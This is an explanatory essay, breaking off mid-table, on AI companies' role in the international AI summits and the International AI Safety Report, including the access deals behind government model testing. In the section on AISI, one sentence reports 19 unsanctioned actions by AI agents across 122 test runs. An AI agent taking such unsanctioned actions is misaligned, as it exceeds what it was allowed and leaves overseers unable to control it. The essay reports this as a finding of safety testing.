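# Company involvement in the AI summit commitments and the International AI Safety Report

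## The summit texts, the Report and the parts companies played in them

Governments have met at four summits on artificial intelligence since November 2023, in Bletchley Park in England, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. These meetings produced declarations by states, voluntary promises by companies, and a scientific review called the *International AI Safety Report* (the Report). The Report and many of the promises concern general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many kinds of tasks, such as writing text, making images or programming. A fairly small number of companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, build the most capable of these models. Staff from these companies have taken part in the process since Bletchley, and people disagree about how much they shaped the texts.

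### The four summits

The UK government hosted the first summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. Guests included ministers, officials, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, according to *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (Perrigo, 2023). On the first day the states issued a joint text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories focused on "frontier" AI, chiefly meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. They warned of possible "catastrophic" harm and wrote that developers of such models have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed the declaration, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. No company signed.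 The declaration contains no penalty for a state that ignores it, and the human rights lawyer Rachovitsa classes it as a political commitment in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*.

On the second day at Bletchley, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that companies had promised to give governments early access to their models for safety tests. Perrigo found little detail in the promise and pointed out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already agreed to something similar with the UK in June. A minister told the UK Parliament that the government had also worked with leading developers before the summit to get them to publish their safety policies. Sunak also announced the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a state body that tests models and that the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, and the Report, with the Turing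 Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as its chair.

South Korea and the UK hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It was smaller than the first, and the organisers added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024) by the Washington think tank CSIS. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which the Australian government has published, and ministers issued a separate statement the next day. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed up to the summit's better-known product, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). Each agreed to publish a safety framework setting out which risks it tests for, what levels of risk it will not accept and what it does when a risk nears those levels. The full text, archived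 in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), uses the phrase "voluntary commitments" and contains no sanction for breaking them. By February 2025 the UK government had added more signatories to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

France and India co-chaired the third summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Its main text, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, deals mostly with access to AI, energy, jobs and international cooperation. The copy released by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. The United States and the UK did not sign. A spokesperson for the British prime minister told Reuters (Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill) that Britain would only sign up to initiatives in its national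 interest. The US gave no immediate reason. EU governments had approved the text a few days earlier as a non-binding instrument, according to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025).

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) gives a longer list of signatories for Paris. It adds international organisations, research institutes, advocacy groups and one company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. If that list is right, Paris is a small exception to the usual pattern, in which states sign one text and companies another.

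The New Delhi summit in February 2026 went back to separate texts for states and companies. States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, which Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes as nonbinding. Both the US and China endorsed it. Published counts of its signatories differ because countries kept joining. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a total of 88 countries and organisations on 21 February and 91 a few days later. The list kept by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now has 90 countries, including the UK, plus the EU and the UN's agricultural development fund, IFAD. On 19 February, companies announced voluntary "Frontier AI Impact Commitments" on measuring how people use AI in the economy and testing models across languages and cultures. *The Big Picture*,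 by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among these companies, alongside Indian firms such as Sarvam AI.

| Summit | Main texts | Who signed | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand later | No, a political commitment |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | 10 countries and the EU | No, a statement by leaders |
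| Seoul, May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies; others later | No, voluntary |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission; one list adds Hugging Face and other non-state bodies | No, a non-binding instrument |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 90 countries, the EU and IFAD | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Frontier AI Impact Commitments | US, Canadian and Indian AI companies | No, voluntary |

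### The Report and its editions

The Report has no signatories, unlike the summit texts, which states or companies sign. Governments at Bletchley asked for a shared scientific account of what advanced AI can do and what risks it carries, and the UK commissioned Bengio to deliver it, with a secretariat at AISI. Independent experts write the Report, and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advises Bengio, the chair. Companies may comment on a draft but have no vote on its content. The Report summarises research and does not recommend policies, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

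An interim edition came out in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025, and Bengio's team presented it at the Paris summit. Because AI was moving quickly, the team then published two shorter key updates, both available on the Australian government's site. The *First key update* (2025), dated 15 October 2025, covers new capabilities and their implications for risk. The *Second key update* (2025), dated 25 November, covers technical safeguards and risk management. The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before the New Delhi meeting. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) confirms the publication date.

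The Report is separate from the work of a newer United Nations body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, though the two are easy to confuse. Bengio also co-chairs the panel, with Maria Ressa, and it released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel covers a wider field than the Report, including culture, human rights and child safety.

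### Five ways a company can take part

"Involvement" can mean anything from a chief executive posing for a photograph to an engineer rewriting a paragraph. Five kinds of participation matter for the summit texts and the Report:

- Signing: a company puts its name to a public promise, as 16 did in Seoul.
- Negotiating wording: company staff sit with officials while a text or its groundwork takes shape, as seven tech companies did in a working group before Paris.
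- Advising on a background paper: staff tell officials what is feasible while the officials write a document to inform the talks, for instance one like the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a paper on developers' safety practices that accompanied Bletchley.
- Reviewing a draft: staff read a text before publication and send comments, as 18 firms and organisations listed under "Industry" did for the 2026 edition of the Report.
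- Supplying the evidence others cite: a company publishes findings and independent writers rely on them, as Bengio and colleagues relied on AI companies' security analyses for evidence that state-associated groups use AI in cyber operations.

It is easy to verify that a company signed the Seoul commitments, but its signature doesn't show who chose the wording. The UK government's official announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), describes the companies' role in two different ways. In its summary, the UK wrote that the two host governments "have secured" the commitment from the companies, which suggests that the companies accepted it. Further down, South Korea's minister welcomed commitments "established by global AI companies in collaboration with" the governments, which suggests that the companies helped to make them.

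Negotiation usually leaves less of a record. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Singh and Verdier, the co-chairs of the Paris working group, says that the group included 29 states, six international organisations, seven tech companies and ten civil society organisations, and worked for seven months. It does not name the companies or report who argued for what, and the group's task was to map the needs of AI governance, not to draft rules. The group's existence is therefore good evidence that companies took part in the preparations for Paris, but poor evidence that any sentence in the final Statement came from them. Much the same is true of Bletchley, where the main discussions were held in private. Vidushi Marda, a delegate from a non-profit, told Perrigo that most of the important decisions were "pretty opaque to us" even from inside the room.

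The list of reviewers includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but also Deloitte, a consultancy, so "industry" here covers more than AI developers. Nine of the original 16 Seoul signatories are on the list, so they commented on a scientific text that discusses the kind of promises they had already made about their own conduct.

A safety framework that a company publishes to fulfil a summit commitment can also become evidence in the Report about how the industry manages risk, even if the company never asks for a change to a draft. Developers that signed in Seoul undertook to publish such frameworks. Bengio and colleagues then reported that 12 companies had published or updated frameworks in 2025, listing this among the notable developments since their previous edition.

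### Accuracy and framing

Arguments about company influence on a text concern both its technical accuracy and its framing. A text is technically accurate if its statements about what AI systems can do and how people test them are true and current. Its framing is the choice of which risks to cover, in what order and words, and which remedies to present as normal.

Staying current is hard in this field because an accurate figure can be out of date within a year. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before.

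Accurate statements can mislead through their framing. An invented example is "In testing, the model failed to complete the simulated cyberattack in 90 of 100 attempts." If the count is exact and the test is sound, the sentence is accurate. Most readers will find it reassuring, but it also means that the model succeeded ten times, and an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A writer could also make the same result sound alarming by stating that "the model can carry out cyberattacks" and omitting the 90 failures and the simulated target. An expert who checked these sentences only for factual errors might approve them all.

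Remedies raise the same difficulty. In the New Delhi Declaration, the signatories "recognize the importance of" "industry-led voluntary measures" and "appropriate policy frameworks", among other things, for secure AI, according to the text from India's Ministry of External Affairs. The passage presents voluntary action by companies as one of the ordinary answers to AI risk. This is a choice of framing rather than a factual error that a reviewer could correct, and a host government might make it for its own reasons without any company asking. States also revise these texts among themselves, as with the draft that the Council of the EU circulated as *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), in which the number of participating countries was still blank.

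### Three views of company influence

The first view is that company staff made the texts more accurate and workable because they have first-hand knowledge of the models and tests.

The second is that company staff tilted the account of risk, towards the dangers, words and remedies that suit the companies that employ them.

According to the third view, the Report's procedures kept company influence on it small, because independent writers decided what went in.

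The first two can both be true of the same text, since a reviewer may correct a number and soften a sentence in one set of comments. The third applies only to the Report, because its procedures never governed the Seoul commitments, which the companies themselves made.

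## The case that company staff made the texts more accurate and workable

People who defend the companies' role in these texts argue that developers know things officials don't. Only developers run the largest models before release and see the full results of their tests, and officials who lack that knowledge are liable to ask for the wrong things. The companies' promises are also voluntary, so they work only if the companies that sign them can carry them out. Officials and companies have each made parts of this case in public, and a 2023 negotiation over access to models shows how it held up in practice.

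### What developers knew and officials didn't

Governments developed earlier technologies of comparable risk, such as nuclear weapons, so officials could follow progress from the inside. Private companies build today's most advanced AI, as TIME noted in a profile of Matt Clifford, the technology investor who represented Sunak in preparing for Bletchley. Clifford said that governments have protocols for talking to each other, but until 2023 they had none for talking to OpenAI and Anthropic.

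Clifford gave MPs an example a week after the summit, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). OpenAI finished GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022 and spent the next six months testing it, largely with its own staff and a few outside contractors. During that time, hardly anyone else could have told a government what GPT-4 could do. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) says more generally that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the top AI companies, and that no outsider could verify the results.

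The UK government had few AI experts of its own. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government team that became AISI, told a House of Lords committee in September 2023 that the civil service had brilliant people but lacked technical expertise. According to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he had hired ten researchers with frontier experience in 11 weeks, while private employers were offering such people ten times the pay.

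Officials therefore concluded that the state had to learn from the companies, which did not require trusting them. Sunak told reporters at Bletchley that to regulate the technology, "we need to understand what these models are capable of" (BNN Bloomberg, 2023). The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) wanted a neutral third party to develop the tests, because otherwise companies might be "marking their own homework". Under the department's founding paper for AISI, companies would share their expertise, possibly by lending staff. Clifford rejected the charge of "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the firms they are supposed to restrain. He argued that the summit had put the burden of scrutiny on a few very large companies and spared small ones.

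Not everyone accepted that only the companies had the relevant knowledge. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge who sat beside Hogarth at the Lords hearing, said that talk of missing expertise left him "a little annoyed". He had worked with government for seven years, and he complained that people had paid little attention to existing public investments in AI research. Clifford told MPs that private firms, for their part, could not adequately test for some national security risks because they did not know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats. Sound testing therefore required knowledge from both the companies and government.

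The companies also disagreed with each other. Clifford said open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, were one of the hardest subjects in the Bletchley talks. Hogarth told the Lords that companies such as Meta and Stability AI released models openly as part of a business strategy, while closed models can help a leading company stay ahead. Staff from two companies could each give officials accurate technical advice that favoured their own employer's way of releasing models.

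### The reasons companies gave for taking part

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, is a non-profit whose members are AI developers, and it attended both Bletchley and Seoul alongside them. It wrote in its *Progress update*, "Our goal is to inform and educate, not to lobby". After all its members had signed the Seoul commitments, the Forum still listed "what should a coherent safety framework entail?" among the urgent open questions, and it set up a group to work out common elements. This supports the argument about workability, since people who had already tried to write such a document were well placed to say what it could contain. It also means that the companies signed a commitment and later helped define its content.

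Several signatories gave similar reasons in the statements the UK government published with the commitments. Anna Makanju of OpenAI pointed to the safety framework the company had adopted the year before, and particularly welcomed the emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science". Brad Smith of Microsoft wrote that safety frameworks would have to keep pace with the science. Company staff had good reason to know that a rigid test drafted in May 2024 might well have been useless a year later.

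Other statements in the same announcement dealt more with framing than with accuracy. Nick Clegg of Meta promoted the company's open models and asked for "continued streamlining of international initiatives". Aidan Gomez of the Canadian developer Cohere praised a growing focus on misinformation, data security and bias, and wanted effort to go first to the risks most likely to cause problems. All the statements were written for a government press release, so they show how the companies wished to explain themselves, and none describes company staff correcting a sentence.

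Claims about what is workable are also hard to check. When a company tells officials that something cannot be done, it may be impossible, or the company may only find it expensive or unwelcome. An official who needs the company's advice usually cannot easily tell which. A later section covers whether the signatories kept the promises they had called workable.

### The negotiation over model access

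TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives the fullest account of the 2023 talks. In May 2023 Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. After discussing economic opportunities, he turned to risk and got all three to agree that British officials could test their latest models before release. About three weeks later he announced at a London conference that the companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

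The government had negotiated this wording with the companies but had not settled the technical details, and a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what it meant. Access might mean getting a complete copy of a model, running the model on government hardware secure enough for questions about nuclear secrets or bioweapons, or connecting to a model on the company's own computers, where company staff could watch the tests. GovAI's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, which appeared the same week as the announcement, also warned that nobody had yet put the pledge into operation. Drawing on interviews with lab and government staff, it suggested a voluntary pilot in which companies would share information about their models' capabilities and their use of computing power.

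Officials also asked for the models' weights, the large set of numbers that a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Someone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the company, retrain it, remove its safeguards and study its internal workings. The weights are the most valuable thing an AI company owns.

The companies considered the request unacceptable. They had spent millions of dollars protecting their models from theft, and they expected that if they gave the weights to one government, others would ask too, including undemocratic ones. Bloomberg Law's *UK Seeks Greater Access to AI Companies’ Technology* (2023) cites a Financial Times report from late September, when the talks were still going on, that developers also feared exposing proprietary information. An Anthropic spokesperson said that sharing weights would have "significant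 security implications". The company proposed access through an API, which lets outsiders send queries to a model that stays on the company's computers. Information Age's *UK government calls for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit* also quotes a person close to the discussions, who said the companies were "not being obstructive" and had reasonable concerns.

It soon became clear that the UK could run its planned tests through a chat interface, much as an ordinary user would. The government dropped its request, and according to TIME, officials privately conceded that making it had been a mistake.

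Clifford told MPs in November 2023 that "We have not asked at this stage for full model weights", whereas TIME reported that the government had asked and then given up. The words "at this stage" may refer only to the detailed agreements then under negotiation, which would reconcile the two accounts, but Clifford did not explain them. The accounts agree on the technical reason. Clifford told the committee that governments should test a model in whatever form the public will receive it. If the public will only be able to use a model as a chatbot, testing the chatbot is enough. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own data, testers should try that too. If a company plans to release the weights openly, testers need the full model. Under this rule, the UK could do without the weights of a closed model such as GPT-4.

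The remaining dispute was over testing models on company computers, where company staff might watch. Some researchers worried that a company could then adjust a model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. AISI's testers agreed not to type classified information into the models, and they used harmless substitutes. "Instead of asking about a dangerous virus, you can ask about some harmless virus", said Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist. A model that can give detailed laboratory advice about the harmless virus could do the same for the dangerous one.

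### Knowledge and bargaining power

TIME interpreted the same events more harshly, calling them an early sign of "where the real power lay" between the British government and the companies. Officials came to believe that staying on good terms with the companies mattered far more than pressing them, because AISI could not do its job without their models.

Even if the UK had held a legal right to the weights, a chat interface would have been enough for the tests planned in 2023, and a second copy of the weights would have given thieves another target. The companies had the better technical case on these two points, and a well-informed government with full legal powers might have reached the same conclusion. TIME does not say who realised that a chat interface would be enough. If AISI's own researchers did, the episode supports hiring experts into government as much as listening to company staff.

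Other parts of the outcome depended on bargaining power. The companies had an interest, however reasonable, in protecting their intellectual property and avoiding a precedent, and officials had no legal means of overriding it. Officials also held back because they feared losing access altogether. Clifford told MPs that the wider testing agreement announced at Bletchley was not law and that companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". In *Matt Clifford*, a later interview with Schneider, he recalled starting the job with a narrow question about AI, "What can we trade here?", and then finding that everything had to fit into the UK's whole relationship with big tech. Parliament was considering an online safety bill at the time, which various people in the industry disliked.

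The compromise over logs falls somewhere between the two. The UK knew why secrecy mattered and won a real concession, so the companies did not simply dictate terms, but AISI had to take the companies' word that they kept no logs.

The private admission of a mistake is also narrower than it first seems. Irving told TIME that AISI could not confidently rule out all risks with its tests, and that some of the experiments needed for more confidence could only be done inside the companies, at least with the access AISI then had. In early 2025 AISI lacked the staff, infrastructure and access to examine weights for dangers. Irving said, "We will ask again, more intensely, if we need that access in the future."

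The companies helped word the promise of "early or priority access", and the result was so vague that the government did not know what it had been promised. The useful technical corrections came later, in talks about how to carry out the promise. The episode is therefore good evidence that company staff can make an arrangement more workable, but not that they make its published wording clearer.

### AISI's dependence on company goodwill

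AISI's founding paper said that its work "will depend on access to frontier AI systems", but gave AISI no power to demand it. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," Irving told TIME, adding that AISI had little choice while companies' cooperation was voluntary.

AISI's access to unreleased models was patchy at first. In spring 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, cited Politico reporting that only Google DeepMind had let AISI test a model before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. By January 2025 AISI had tested 16 models, at least three before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

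Supporters of the voluntary system can point to results since then. An article from CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, reports that the AI Security Institute (AISI) found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed before release. Its author, who holds a Google Public Policy Fellowship, attributes the companies' trust in AISI partly to its recruiting from them. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, and its technical chief, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model for safety testing, and that it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

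Recruitment has given the state much of the expertise it lacked in 2023, but the state still relies on companies for the models. AISI has nonetheless reported findings that the companies would hardly welcome. In July 2026 it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 test runs of agents powered by Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Two months later, reports emerged that both companies would withhold new models from AISI. Anthropic had declined to submit one for the second time in a month, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*. The timing alone does not show that the findings led to the refusals, but the refusals show how easily a company can withdraw.

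This dependence also matters for the Report, because AISI houses its secretariat. AISI needs the companies' cooperation to test models, and it supports the people who write about those companies' risks. That is a reason to look closely at the Report's text, but it does not show that anyone softened it.

During 2026 more people called for a legal power to replace reliance on companies' goodwill. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, proposed a regulator that could compel companies to hand over models for testing, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed "lack of statutory powers for model access" among the gaps in UK policy. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory testing in December,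 as Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported. He feared that the UK could lose access to the technology if it passed a law without other countries doing the same. In 2023 officials had worried that AISI would lose its access to models for testing if they pressed the companies.

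## The case that company staff tilted how risk is described

Officials who rely on companies for models and expertise also hear those companies' views on what is dangerous. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, points out that these companies have interests of their own. Critics of the summits believe officials' dependence on them distorted the official account of risk.

Critics make three different charges, often without separating them. Some say that companies drew attention away from harms AI already causes and towards hypothetical future ones. Some say that companies played risks down. Others object that the normal answer to AI risk became measures companies had already chosen for themselves, such as voluntary testing and self-set thresholds (levels of capability or risk at which a company says it will add safeguards or stop).

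### Present harms and future ones

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and experts published an open letter to Sunak. The TUC, the UK's trade union federation, coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. The signatories included Amnesty International, the American union federation AFL-CIO and Mozilla, according to the coordinators' press release, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023).

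The signatories called the summit "a closed door event" that focused on remote "existential risks" from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They listed harms that people already faced, such as losing a job because of an algorithm, getting an unfair loan profile because of a postcode, and living under biometric surveillance. They told Sunak that tackling these problems would also lay the foundations for managing later ones. On the same day, The Citizens' *AI Summit Press Release* (2023) announced a rival "People's Summit". Its organiser, Clara Maguire, said that the official event looked years ahead and ignored the damage AI was already doing.

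Abigail Burke of the Open Rights Group argued in Byline Times' *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government’s AI Summit* that because companies profit from AI systems, they have "a really vested interest in punting the discussions about AI risks and harms" into a theoretical future. Companies would have to pay to comply with a law against biased automated decisions because it would apply to products already on sale, while a rule for models that nobody has built yet costs them little today and may never apply.

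Some of the summit's guests agreed with the outside critics. After states had signed the Bletchley Declaration, 11 attending organisations published another letter complaining that the summit had overlooked discrimination, economic displacement and exploitation, according to Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?*. Both letters are good evidence of who attended and what was on the agenda, but neither group pointed to a document that a company had changed.

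Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI executives do something new by advertising the danger of their own products. When scientists linked smoking to disease, tobacco executives answered that more research was needed, and other industries copied them. He says that talk of a future AI catastrophe makes present harms look small and suggests that only the makers can control the technology. As evidence, he points out that US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023, however, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated a warning about existential risk from an open letter that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed that May.

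This shows that the warning in a letter with company signatures reached a leading politician. It doesn't show that companies planned the shift, and Kayser-Bril himself thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it. ChatGPT also appeared between 2021 and 2023, and its popularity brought a wide audience to what Perrigo calls a "formerly-niche school of thought" about existential risk. Officials might have changed their minds because the technology had changed.

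The complaint has continued since the Bletchley summit, and the Report's scope became narrower in 2026. *Brainrot* (2026) presents addiction and deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising, as overlooked risks of AI. The paper links current priorities in AI safety to company-led initiatives and technical research. It also notes that companies compete for policymakers' attention with think tanks, advocacy groups and academics, who press their own concerns.

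### Playing risks down

Other critics accuse companies of making AI sound safer than it is. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists hiding or minimising harms among industry tactics. An expert interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) said that executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts in conversation as out of date, and say that the engineers who really understand AI are not afraid of it.

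Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, wanted a moratorium on advanced general AI. Before Bletchley he warned that powerful companies were trying to "capture" the summit and escape real regulation, according to Sumability's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticism Over Tech Firms' Influence and Vague Agenda*. He feared that companies would go on building dangerous systems regardless, not that the summit took extreme risk too seriously. At Bletchley he was more positive, and told Perrigo that the UK had done "something really phenomenal".

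Companies can also affect how risky AI looks by paying for research. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites a 2020 study by Abdalla and Abdalla, which found that a large majority of the computer science academics it examined had at some point worked for big technology companies or taken their money. The paper also criticises an article calling for evidence-based AI policy, because five of its 17 authors had business affiliations that the article did not disclose. Such funding could influence a scientific review even if no company employee commented on a draft. But funding is only a reason to check the research, since a funded result may be correct.

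Companies are accused both of distracting readers and of playing risks down, but these aims would lead to different edits to a text. If a draft had one paragraph on software that wrongly refuses people benefits and another on future models that escape human control, a company that wanted to distract readers would try to shorten the first and would leave the second alone or make it more alarming. A company that wanted AI to look safe would soften both.

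To support the charge of distraction, a critic would need drafts in which coverage of present harms shrank after company staff commented, or messages in which companies asked officials to put extreme risks on the agenda. To support the charge of playing risks down, the critic would need company comments that weakened a warning, or internal test results that were worse than what the company told the writers. If a text became more alarming about loss of control at a company's request, that would support the charge of distraction and count against the charge of playing risks down. If a critic treats a change in either direction as proof of tilt, no text could disprove the charge.

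Both charges can be true if companies minimise the danger of today's models and stress the danger of tomorrow's. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running the start-up Inflection AI, came close to this at Bletchley when he told reporters that he saw no evidence of "any significant catastrophic harms" from models the size of GPT-4. He said that models 10 to 1,000 times larger would arrive within three or four years, and that it was sensible to ask whether those could cause such harms. This position suited a company with models to sell, but it was also a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2023, when the public had been using GPT-4 for months without a catastrophe.

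### Voluntary measures as the normal answer

Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, made the best-known case against the remedies. She was one of three civil society representatives who took part in the summit's second day, according to AI Now Institute's *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing*. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (Kak, 2023), she welcomed the momentum towards independent tests of models before release. But she called the companies' agreement "fragile" and said it would remain so until lawmakers wrote it into national law.

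Kak asked why a developer would change a product in ways that hurt its profits, and whether testers would have enough money, access and legal protection to be independent. She also wanted a rule that a company could not release a system widely until it had dealt with the risks testers found, but the pledge announced that day did not include one.

She was harsher when she spoke to Perrigo. "There has been a complete industry capture of this conversation," she said, adding that the summit in many ways reflected it. She argued that even new regulation would entrench companies' interests if they set the tone. Her main worry was the concentration of data, computing power and talent in a few companies, which a safety test does not change.

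Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, questioned starting from risks at all. Under a risk-based approach, regulators identify what could go wrong with a technology and sort the problems into categories. Mitchell preferred to start from people's rights and ask how to protect them. She told Scientific American that she became suspicious when so many companies readily accepted the risk-based approach at Bletchley and similar events. Their readiness is consistent with her suspicion, but they might also have accepted the approach because it is sensible.

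Other observers saw the voluntary measures as progress. The blog post *On the UK Summit* praised the government's push for the largest AI companies to publish safety policies. Outsiders could now compare the policies, press for better ones and ask governments to turn them into law. On this view, voluntary policies are a first step, whereas Kak feared governments would stop there.

A critic who claims that company practice displaced something stronger would have to show that governments had a stricter measure within reach and gave it up. Sunak said before the summit that the UK would not "rush to regulate" a technology it did not yet understand. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute replied, in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), that this ignored years of research into how AI works and how to reduce its social and ethical risks. If he was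 right, the government already knew enough to regulate some uses of AI. Choosing voluntary measures would then have been a political decision, but this would not show that companies made it.

### How "frontier AI" entered government language

Critics often cite the phrase "frontier AI" as a sign of company influence. In June 2023, when GovAI proposed that the UK collect information from developers, it still used the term "foundation models", meaning large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. A month later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) used "frontier AI" for highly capable foundation models that could plausibly have capabilities dangerous enough "to pose severe risks to public safety". Its 24 authors included Jade Leung, who led OpenAI's governance team before she joined AISI, and Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank.

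Leading developers founded the Frontier Model Forum in the same month. By September the British government had a Frontier AI Taskforce. The phrase "frontier AI" appeared in the Bletchley Declaration in November, and later in the titles of the company commitments made in Seoul and New Delhi.

The UK government changed the definition of "frontier AI" when it adopted the term. In the paper, a model had to be potentially dangerous to count. The government's definition depended only on how capable a model was, so officials could discuss a model as frontier AI before anyone had shown that it was dangerous. Under both definitions, the models that qualify change as technology advances. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) keeps this feature by not setting a fixed level of computing power, and it extends the term to agents and robots built on such models.

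Scientific American pointed out that "frontier AI", a term in the summit's official schedule, resembles the name of the industry's Forum. The October letter has "frontier" in quotation marks. In King's College London's *King’s researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), the computer scientist Peta Masters also put quotation marks around "leading frontier AI developers", who she thought had an interest in mystifying non-specialists.

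The choice of a term such as "frontier AI" affects which harms a meeting will discuss. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of terminology, warns that such terms can shape policy agendas and the strength of laws. A bank's loan-scoring program or a police face-recognition system may do serious harm without being among the most advanced systems, so a summit on frontier AI has little reason to discuss it. Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution, who attended the Bletchley summit, told Scientific American that the talk of frontier models also left out harm to data labellers, who prepare the examples that models learn from.

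*What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a forum post, defends the phrase as "very helpful" for work on the most advanced models, but adds that AI governance should not deal with those models alone.

The dates are consistent with the government having borrowed the phrase from people linked to companies, but they don't show how the phrase reached it. Officials might have picked it up from the Forum, from company staff who advised on the Bletchley papers, or from researchers who moved between companies, think tanks and government. The 2023 paper is also weak evidence of a plot against regulation, because it discusses how to define frontier AI precisely enough for binding rules.

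### Research on how companies influence AI policy

Wei and colleagues studied company influence through 17 interviews, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, in January and February 2024. They spoke with experts on AI policy, including congressional staff, academics and think tank employees. Most were in the United States, with three from EU civil society and one from the UK. The team did not approach anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer asked what regulation should achieve and what companies wanted, then showed a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

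| Channel of influence | Meaning | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
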